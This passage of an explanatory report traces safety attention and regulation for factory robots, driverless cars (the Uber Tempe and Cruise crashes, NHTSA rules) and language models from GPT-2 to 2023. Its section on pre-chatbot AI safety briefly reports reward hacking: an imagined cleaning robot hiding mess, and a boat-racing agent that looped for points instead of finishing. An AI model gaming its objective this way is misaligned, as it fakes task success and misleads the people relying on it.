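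Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the system takes 0.1 seconds to react. The arm approaches at 1 metre per second, then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The minimum distance is 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, plus a margin for sensor errors and outstretched hands. A slower arm travels less far before it stops, so it can work closer to people.

Another method, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its force. The arm is light and rounded, and it stops when its sensors detect resistance. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets limits for different parts of the body, based partly on experiments that measured when pressure begins to hurt. The limit for steady force on the chest is 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kg, while the robot that killed the Michigan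 operator in 1984 had no such limit.

### Voluntary standards and general laws

*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) dates the US industry's robot safety standard, R15.06, to 1982. ISO published the first edition of its own, ISO 10218, in 1992. It revised the requirements for robots in 2006 and added a second part in 2011 on how to install robots and build cells around them. The American standard was revised to match in 2012, and ISO/TS 15066 followed with detailed guidance on robots that work beside people.

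The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated most of that guidance. It also specified how reliable safety functions must be and added cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who reprograms a robot might disable its protections. ISO replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application" because safety depends on the whole task, including whether the robot is holding something dangerous, such as a knife.

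Compliance with these standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, has no rule specific to robots, so it relies on general requirements. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury, and OSHA's machinery rules require guards, as well as lockout during maintenance. An inspector can cite an employer under these requirements for leaving a robot unfenced, and can use an industry standard as evidence that the hazard was recognised. US workplace safety law mostly applies to employers, whereas the EU's Machinery Regulation applies to manufacturers.

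An early OSHA instruction listed R15.06 and NIOSH's 1984 alert as guidelines for robot safety. OSHA later worked with NIOSH and the industry's trade association to update the robot chapter of its technical manual. Inspectors use the manual when they visit plants with robots, according to FMLink's *How to safely work with industrial robot systems, from OSHA and NIOSH*, but the manual doesn't create new duties.

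The law already covered dangerous machinery, so binding duties applied to robots without much debate about robots in particular. This is what the novelty explanation predicts for an older kind of machine. It also means engineers and companies set most of the detailed requirements for robots, with little input from legislators.

### Deaths and injuries since 1992

The main US records differ in what they count and how researchers found the cases.

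| Source | What it counts | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIOSH | US deaths | 1992–2015 | 61 | 2.5 |
| Layne | US deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 1.6 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Accidents in reports of severe injuries to OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Compensation claims in Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 54 |

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for terms such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths over the 26 years, very few in a country where about 5,000 workers die from injuries at work each year. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power hit the worker. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor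 or looking for a fault.

NIOSH (2017) had earlier reported 61 deaths, although it covered two fewer years. Its data came from the same census, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017). NIOSH didn't explain how it reached 61, and Layne doesn't discuss the difference. The most likely reason is that he excluded deaths where the description mentioned a robot but the robot played no part. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot", for example, include an employee's death from natural causes. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* now gives 41. Layne believes even his count may be too low, because some descriptions lacked detail and his list of search terms was limited.

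Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) studied serious injuries in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, using the reports that employers must send to OSHA after amputations and hospital admissions. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of the 77 accidents, and the typical injuries were severed fingers and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for the other 23, and most of those injuries were broken legs and feet. The reports cover only states where federal OSHA enforces the law, so they leave out Michigan, which tied with Ohio for the most deaths in Layne's count.

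Most of the injuries Suresh and colleagues studied were much less serious. Three reviewers read 2,399 possible cases from Ohio's workers' compensation system and agreed that 1,076 involved robots. In 85% of these, the worker missed a week of work or less. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, so the total includes many injuries that a robot's movement didn't cause.

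Ohio's annual claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues think that better safety standards may have contributed, but they can't establish this from their data. They couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every company. Ohio's manufacturing workforce also shrank over the period, and the pandemic shut many plants in 2020, the final year. Even so, the fall is encouraging because robots were becoming more common.

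Calculating deaths per robot requires an estimate of how many robots were in use, which Layne doesn't give. CDC put the US total at 6,200 in 1982. A plausible range for the average between 1992 and 2017 is 100,000 to 200,000, given industry estimates of roughly 50,000 in the early 1990s and more than 250,000 by 2017. With an average of 100,000 robots, 26 years amount to 2.6 million robot-years, and

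41 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 16 deaths per million robot-years.

With 200,000 robots, the rate is about 8 deaths per million robots per year. On these estimates, a plant with 1,000 robots would have one death every 60 to 130 years on average. NIOSH's earlier count would give about 13 to 25 deaths per million robots per year.

Deaths per robot have probably fallen. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the last 13, while the average number of robots probably at least doubled. If it doubled, deaths per robot fell by about 42%. The real fall may be larger, because the descriptions also became more detailed, which should have made later deaths easier to find. But the number of robots is a crude measure of exposure. A robot that jams every day puts people at more risk than one that runs untouched for a month, and no national record shows how many hours workers spend within reach of robots.

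All of these counts are uncertain because there are no standard injury codes for robots, which NIOSH said makes it hard to tell how often such injuries happen (Claims Journal, 2019). Investigators in Washington State have to search injury records for keywords, according to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*. In 2023, more than 40 years after Williams died, Layne wrote that federal statisticians were considering separate codes for robots.

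### Neglected or contained?

Factory robots got some publicity. After a death in Japan, London's Daily Telegraph reported that a robot had gone berserk, according to *Beware of robots!*, a 1982 newspaper article. British regulators and the machine tool industry were already drafting guidelines. In 1985 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, warned about robot hazards, citing the 1981 accident (Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*). Decades later NIOSH was still referring to "continuing headlines" about workers hurt or killed by robots, according to FMLink's *NIOSH publication explores working safely with robots*. Reporters evidently covered robots that couldn't speak, but the coverage doesn't seem to have led to a lasting political debate.

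That would be a sign of neglect if the harm were large or growing, or if nobody were working to prevent it. The evidence suggests that the problem is largely contained. Deaths are rare and have stayed roughly level as the number of robots has grown, engineers have repeatedly revised the standards, and inspectors can enforce general safety law.

Workers still die in ways that investigators described in the 1980s. NIOSH's report on the 1984 death advised trainers to tell workers not to assume that a stopped robot will stay stopped. In December 2015, a worker at a water bottling plant in Washington State reached under a driverless forklift to remove plastic that was interfering with its sensors. The forklift started moving again and crushed the worker. Earlier that year, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany had crushed a man who was installing it. CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*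 argued that such cases showed a need for further safety measures.

These accidents probably got little publicity largely because nearly all the victims were at work. Their employers could decide who went near the robot, train them and put up a fence. This made the risk easier to control and kept it out of public view. Compensation systems usually pay injured workers without a trial, and the law often prevents them from suing their employer. Williams's family got their jury verdict by suing the manufacturer instead. People outside the plant were in no danger, so they had little personal reason to demand new rules.

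Driverless cars don't converse either, yet three in four people in the 2024 British survey were worried about them. Unlike factory robots, cars share the streets with the public. The lack of debate about factory robots can therefore be explained at least as well by their confinement as by their inability to converse. But that doesn't mean they got the right amount of attention. The public may care less about dangers to factory workers, and even if few workers died, a locked power switch could have prevented many of those deaths.

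Robots are also becoming less confined. When NIOSH opened a robotics research centre in 2017, its director, John Howard, said there was "little government guidance or policy" on integrating robots safely into workplaces. Suresh and colleagues point out that the standards still focus on manufacturing, although robots are spreading into service industries. Fences work best when robots stay in one place and engineers know in advance how they will move. Engineers cannot safely assume either of these about humanoid robots with learned controllers.

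## Driverless cars: from the Tempe death of 2018 to the federal rules proposed in 2026

Driverless cars operate among the public, with no barrier around them and no human expected to take over. Crashes in Arizona in 2018 and California in 2023 show how much scrutiny a machine that doesn't converse can attract, and what US law still leaves to the companies.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* calls this the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to supervise the software and take over in an emergency, so the car wasn't strictly driverless.

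The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software tracked her from then on, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
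|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
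| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Emergency detected, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and recent movement. Whenever the software changed an object's type, it discarded the record of movement, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to make a prediction, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would stay in that lane. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

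They had also restricted emergency braking, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the safety driver. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

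A rough calculation shows how much these restrictions mattered. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Braking immediately at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the speed at impact to

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or 18 mph instead of the actual 39, with about a fifth of the energy. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. With that limit in force, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little. Recognising her earlier would have helped far more. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

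Vasquez was the last safeguard, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

Uber had made inattention by its safety drivers more likely and more dangerous. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the safety driver, but managers rarely checked the footage. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving. According to Fortune, the unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

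The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It said contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. When the NTSB reported in late 2019, Arizona still had no process for vetting companies' safety plans before they tested on its roads.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and withdrew more than 90 test cars from Arizona's roads. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The criminal case therefore dealt only with the person in the car, although the NTSB had attributed much of the danger to decisions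 by Uber's managers and engineers.

### How US law regulates a car that drives itself

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, covering equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can sell new models without government approval, though NHTSA can test them afterwards. The standards don't cover driving decisions, such as when to give way or how to react to an unidentified object, because NHTSA assumed that a licensed human would make them. A car can therefore meet every federal standard even if no government has examined the software that drives it.

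NHTSA can still act if that software proves dangerous. A manufacturer must recall vehicles with a safety defect and fix them free of charge, even if the vehicles violate no standard. If the company refuses, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. The remedy for defective driving software is usually an update, so a company can recall thousands of cars without taking any off the road for long.

States license human drivers and decide whether a car may operate without one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and commercial deployment, while its Public Utilities Commission authorises companies to carry paying passengers. Cities have much less power. San Francisco asked the commission to impose safety requirements before letting driverless taxis expand there, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise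 autonomous vehicles* (2023), but the commission authorised the expansion anyway.

After Herzberg's death, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety assessment from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and then evaluate it. NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary, but in June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or the more capable kinds of driver assistance. Under the version of the order in force in 2023, described in NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise, a company had one day to report a specified crash and had to send an update on the tenth day. Each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation.

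NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash solely because a vehicle needed towing. The order has made public many crashes that might otherwise have stayed private, but it doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate.

### How Cruise lost its permit

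Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

A document that Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission contains the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise and GM and the engineering consultancy Exponent's analysis of the crash. The woman landed in front of the Cruise car about 0.8 seconds before it reached her. The software lost track of her and detected only that something was in the way. The software started to brake a quarter of a second before impact, which slowed the car from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. The left front wheel ran over her and the car stopped.

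The car then moved again. Just before impact, its laser sensors had detected little of the woman except a raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The car was programmed to stay where it was after a frontal collision with a person, and to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, until its wheels turned so unevenly that the software registered a fault and stopped it.

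Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided the first impact either. It also concluded that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking, but the software had no equivalent of getting out to look.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed it, and to let the officials ask questions. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The accident had produced 165 pieces of press coverage, and executives were preoccupied with correcting reports that blamed it entirely on their car. The video they showed journalists ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

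NHTSA received a full copy of the video on 3 October, but the written report Cruise filed that day didn't mention the dragging, and neither did its ten-day update. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing on 3 November, according to the NHTSA order.

By then the company had stopped operating driverless cars. The California DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public, and it did so on 24 October (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its order, the DMV gave Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement as one reason. It had already asked the company to halve its fleet after a Cruise taxi was involved in an incident with a fire engine, according to InsideEVs.

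Cruise then suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Chapman, 2024, in *NHTSA*). NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 and required regular reports on software changes, traffic violations and miles driven in each postcode. The Public Utilities Commission had already fined Cruise $112,500, according to SFist (2024).

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's staff had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included GM and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Later in 2024, Cruise admitted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The company agreed to a $500,000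 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, very little for a company on which GM had spent billions. Losing the California permit was much more damaging, because it stopped Cruise's main service and made it harder to regain public trust. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and resources they would need (GM, 2024). How much the crash contributed is unclear from its statement.

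### Miles driven and people injured

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading US operator of paid robotaxi rides and has the most driverless miles to study. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, published a comparison with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers took the human figures from police crash records in the areas where Waymo operated, then adjusted them for the kinds of road Waymo's cars used and for minor injuries that people don't report to the police.

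Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. The 85% figure is less certain because it is based on very few crashes. By September 2025, after 127 million miles, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 80% fewer with any injury.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but outsiders can check some of them. The company must report its crashes to NHTSA, so researchers can compare its counts with the public record. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Neither analysis is fully independent, and choosing the right human benchmark is difficult because a newer car with good brakes should crash less often than an average one, even with the same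 driver. Still, some error in the benchmark probably wouldn't account for reductions this large.

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage says little about them. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles. Over 127 million miles, human drivers with that record would average

1.26 × 1.27 ≈ 1.6 deaths,

and would have about a one in five chance of causing none. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

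Injury rates also omit some dangerous behaviour. A car that passes a stopped school bus doesn't affect the statistics unless it hits someone. According to the Cruise filing, the company's cars had driven more than five million miles before they first injured a pedestrian, but those miles hadn't shown what the software would do with a person trapped under the car. Waymo's results can't establish that another company's cars are safe, since each company uses different sensors and software.

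### More deaths with driver assistance

Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and brake but require a person to supervise them. Many more people have died in crashes involving these systems than in those involving driverless cars. When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen. As in Tempe, people had stopped paying attention to a system that usually worked.

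The raw numbers don't show that driver assistance is more dangerous per mile. People use it over billions of miles, often on motorways, where collisions are less frequent but happen at higher speeds. They may also switch it off when driving becomes difficult. A fair comparison would need to match roads and conditions, and manufacturers haven't published enough data for that.

Regulators have treated driver-assistance systems and driverless cars differently. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software to give inattentive drivers stronger warnings. NHTSA then opened another investigation into whether the update was adequate, while owners continued to use Autopilot. Cruise, by contrast, lost its permit for driverless cars after one crash, in which a woman was injured but survived.

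Both companies' cars attracted scrutiny without using fluent language, so fluency can't explain why regulators treated them differently. Legal responsibility is a better explanation. A person using driver assistance can be held responsible for a crash, and Tesla didn't need a driverless permit that California could withdraw. Civil courts have sometimes put more blame on the company. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a death in 2019, although it assigned most of the fault to the driver.

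### The rules proposed in 2026

Waymo has drawn regulators' attention despite its safety record. In 2026 it recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Officials in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 such cases in the autumn of 2025, some after Waymo had updated its software. The company issued a recall over the problem that December.

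Emergency crews have complained for years about driverless cars that block their way. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told developers to fix the problem and arranged meetings with them. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the government's view that a car unable to interact safely with emergency crews is "a danger to the general public". A police officer can tell a human driver who is blocking an ambulance to move, but if the car is empty, the officer may have to reach a remote operator or find someone who can drive it away.

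Morrison also announced that NHTSA would develop tests of driving competence, which would give the United States its first federal standard for how an automated car drives. The agency plans to list the skills such a car needs, then devise objective, repeatable tests for each. Morrison hoped to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026 and had not yet proposed any test.

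In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, from September 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation promises these standards along with fewer regulatory barriers. The government classifies the testing project as deregulatory, even though it would add a safety requirement. Companies now face different laws in different states, and a single federal test could replace some of them. Whether that would make roads safer depends on how demanding the test is and which powers the states keep.

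NHTSA has moved faster to remove old requirements. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles that humans will never drive. *Law360's NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* makes clear that this was a proposal, although *Claims Journal's NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles (2026)* gives the impression that the decision was final. The cars would still have to stop within the same distance, and NHTSA would keep its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls.

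Morrison told an interviewer that the agency would also consider ending steering-wheel requirements, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). Both changes would help Tesla, whose two-seat Cybercab has no pedals or steering wheel. Removing a pedal that nobody would use does little harm in itself. However, a stopping-distance test only measures how well a car brakes on command. In Tempe, the brakes worked, but the software failed to use them in time.

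In its letter *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), NACTO, an association of city transport officials, asks NHTSA to take account of cities and emergency crews, not only permit new designs. Cities have to deal with blocked streets but usually can't keep a company out, so a national framework that omits their requirements could leave them with even less influence.

Congress has debated national rules for almost a decade. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have let manufacturers sell many more cars that didn't meet standards written for human drivers, but the Senate never approved it. A 2026 bill with the same name would raise each manufacturer's limit on such cars from 2,500 to 90,000 a year. In return, manufacturers would have to prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that their vehicles are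 safe enough. A competing proposal from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal would confine automated vehicles to the roads and conditions their manufacturers designed them for.

### Driverless trucks

A truck can do more harm in a collision than a car can. A fully loaded US truck weighs about 36,000 kg, and at 65 mph it has around 15 million joules of kinetic energy, nearly 80 times as much as a 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h. It also needs much more room to stop, so its sensors have to identify hazards from farther away.

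Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that states are writing rules for driverless trucks without federal regulations to follow. Companies argue that the trucks will save lives and relieve a shortage of drivers. Critics think the trucks are dangerous and will eliminate jobs. In August 2026 the California branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the state's DMV over its new regulations. The union's safety objections could be valid even though it also has members' jobs to protect.

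Some disputes concern rules written without automation in mind. Federal rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put warning triangles on the road, which a truck with nobody aboard can't do. Regulators refused to exempt the driverless truck company Aurora in 2024, then allowed it to use flashing lights on the cab instead in 2025. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* that the federal government has since outlined a clearer path from limited trials to wider use.

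### Too much scrutiny or too little?

People who find the scrutiny excessive can point to about 40,000 deaths a year on US roads, nearly all involving human drivers. If Waymo's cars prevent most serious injuries, rules that delay them will leave more people hurt. The response to the San Francisco crash also seems lopsided. States rarely take other drivers off the road when a human driver hits someone, and the early headlines were about Cruise even though police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault.

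That last comparison is incomplete because human drivers make their mistakes separately, while every car in a fleet may run the same software. If one car misreads a collision and drags someone, the rest may do the same in similar circumstances until engineers correct the fault. Stopping the fleet can therefore be reasonable even if its average record is good. Cruise had also withheld information the DMV needed to judge the risk, and Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

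The opposite complaint, that oversight is too loose, fits what regulators do before a crash better than what they do after one. Arizona let Uber test without examining its plans for keeping safety drivers alert. NHTSA never made the NTSB's proposed safety assessments mandatory. Waymo's cars broke a basic traffic rule by passing stopped school buses on public roads before a recall addressed the fault. Regulators reacted to each of these failures after people outside the companies had already been exposed to the risk.

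Waymo's good record weakens this complaint only for Waymo. The company chose to test cautiously and publish its mileage, and a less careful competitor could enter a permissive state without doing either. A federal driving test would matter most for such a competitor. It would also give good companies more credible evidence than their own assurances, provided NHTSA has enough qualified staff to evaluate the results.

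Driverless cars are a difficult counterexample to the wider claim that AI safety attention follows fluent language. They attract high public concern and extensive news coverage, and their makers must by law report crashes, repair defects and, in California, obtain permits. The lack of a standard for driving is a real gap, but the cars' inability to converse is unlikely to be the cause, because federal law left driving decisions to licensed humans long before software could make them.

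The gap will also be hard to fill for technical reasons. A repeatable test can cover only a limited number of situations, and companies can tune their software to the ones they know about. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before one of them struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

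## Language models: from GPT-2 to the frontier AI bills of 2026

Language models allow a test that driverless cars don't, because they developed in stages. They could write convincing prose by 2019, reached the mass public in late 2022, and became good at breaking into computer systems by 2026. If fluency drives safety attention, alarm should have grown with each more fluent model, rather than later and at different times in response to wide access, general ability or a specific danger.

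### AI safety before fluent models

Researchers worried about AI long before it could hold a conversation. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five kinds of accident. The robot might knock over a vase while taking the quickest route across the room. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might cover the mess instead of cleaning it. It can't ask a human about every object, so it might throw away something valuable. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. It might also use cleaning methods it learned in an office in a factory, where they are dangerous.

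None of these accidents involves language, and neither does a real example that OpenAI published the same year. Researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points rather than for finishing the race. The program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat kept crashing and catching fire, but it outscored human players by about 20%.

Fluent chatbots therefore can't have created the field's fear of dangerous AI, though they may have redirected it. Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of the language model GPT-2 less than three years after the cleaning-robot paper. The shift probably happened because language models were the first systems that could attempt a wide range of tasks, which is what many of these researchers had feared all along. The earlier work also doesn't show that they once paid much attention to real robots. The paper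 used the cleaning robot as a teaching example, and its subject was how machines learn goals rather than how much physical force they can exert.

### GPT-2 alarmed people more than GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, and the model could continue almost any passage in a matching style. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the abuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts, and spam. OpenAI therefore withheld the full version and released a much smaller model first. Larger ones followed, making four sizes in all over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

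OpenAI saw GPT-2's fluency as the danger. It feared that people could use the model to produce believable text cheaply, and wasn't suggesting that the model had a mind. GPT-2 was still erratic. It gave reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

Even so, GPT-2 impressed specialists. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a researcher who had worked on dialogue systems recalled searching a model's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence. GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns left the researcher "pretty shocked". Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. EFF, a digital rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without supporting evidence, while The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts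 of Language Models* (2019) reported that OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse" by the time it released the largest version.

GPT-2 is the best single piece of evidence that AI safety attention follows fluent language. Hardly anyone could use the full model and it couldn't take actions, yet its prose alone started a public argument about safety. But the argument stayed mostly among researchers and technology journalists, and no government imposed a legal duty as a result.

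GPT-3 followed in 2020, with more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) asked people to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3 from ones written by humans. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3 had therefore come close to the ability OpenAI had worried about a year earlier, so if alarm follows fluency, it should have risen.

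Attention to AI safety didn't rise much after GPT-3 came out in 2020. Newspapers marvelled at the model, and The Guardian printed an essay it had written, but governments largely ignored it, so fluency apparently wasn't enough to interest politicians. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and approved each customer, so it could cut off abusers, which may have reassured people. The pandemic also took up most of the news. The fiercest dispute about language models that year was over Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who left after a conflict over a paper on the models' risks.

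Specialists kept studying the risks of language models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks, including discrimination, leaks of private data, fraud and help with writing malicious code. Only three arise specifically from conversation with users, such as the risk that people trust a system too much because it seems human. The paper excluded models that combine language with robotics, because those need their own risk assessments. That was a reasonable limit for one paper, but robots would get little study if many researchers did the same.

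### ChatGPT and the alarm of 2023

ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, ran on an improved version of GPT-3. It wrote better than GPT-3, but the larger change was that anyone with a browser could use it for free. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January. Attention jumped when access widened, as the number-of-users explanation predicts. But the conversational format arrived at the same time, so we can't use the launch to fully separate its effect from that of wide access.

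The reactions of 2023 are more informative, because the people behind them gave reasons. In March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, and no leading laboratory paused. The letter mentioned propaganda, a danger of fluent text, but its main theme was general ability. It warned of lost jobs, of machines that might "outsmart" and replace people, and of AI that was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks".

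Italy's data protection authority did impose a binding duty at the end of March, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority cited a recent data leak, the lack of a legal basis for training on people's data, inaccurate output about real people, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and a question about age. The complaints were mostly about personal data and children, and they mattered because so many people used ChatGPT.

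In February the same authority had blocked Replika, a chatbot sold as a virtual friend, because of the risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika had far fewer users than ChatGPT, and nobody thought it could design a weapon, so its effect as a companion is the best explanation for the order.

By the end of 2023 the debate had reached heads of government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI was calling for licences for powerful models and the EU was revising its AI Act to cover generative AI. In November the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models as well as narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The declaration singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology and also mentioned disinformation, but few of the signatories'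 concerns depended on a machine sounding human.

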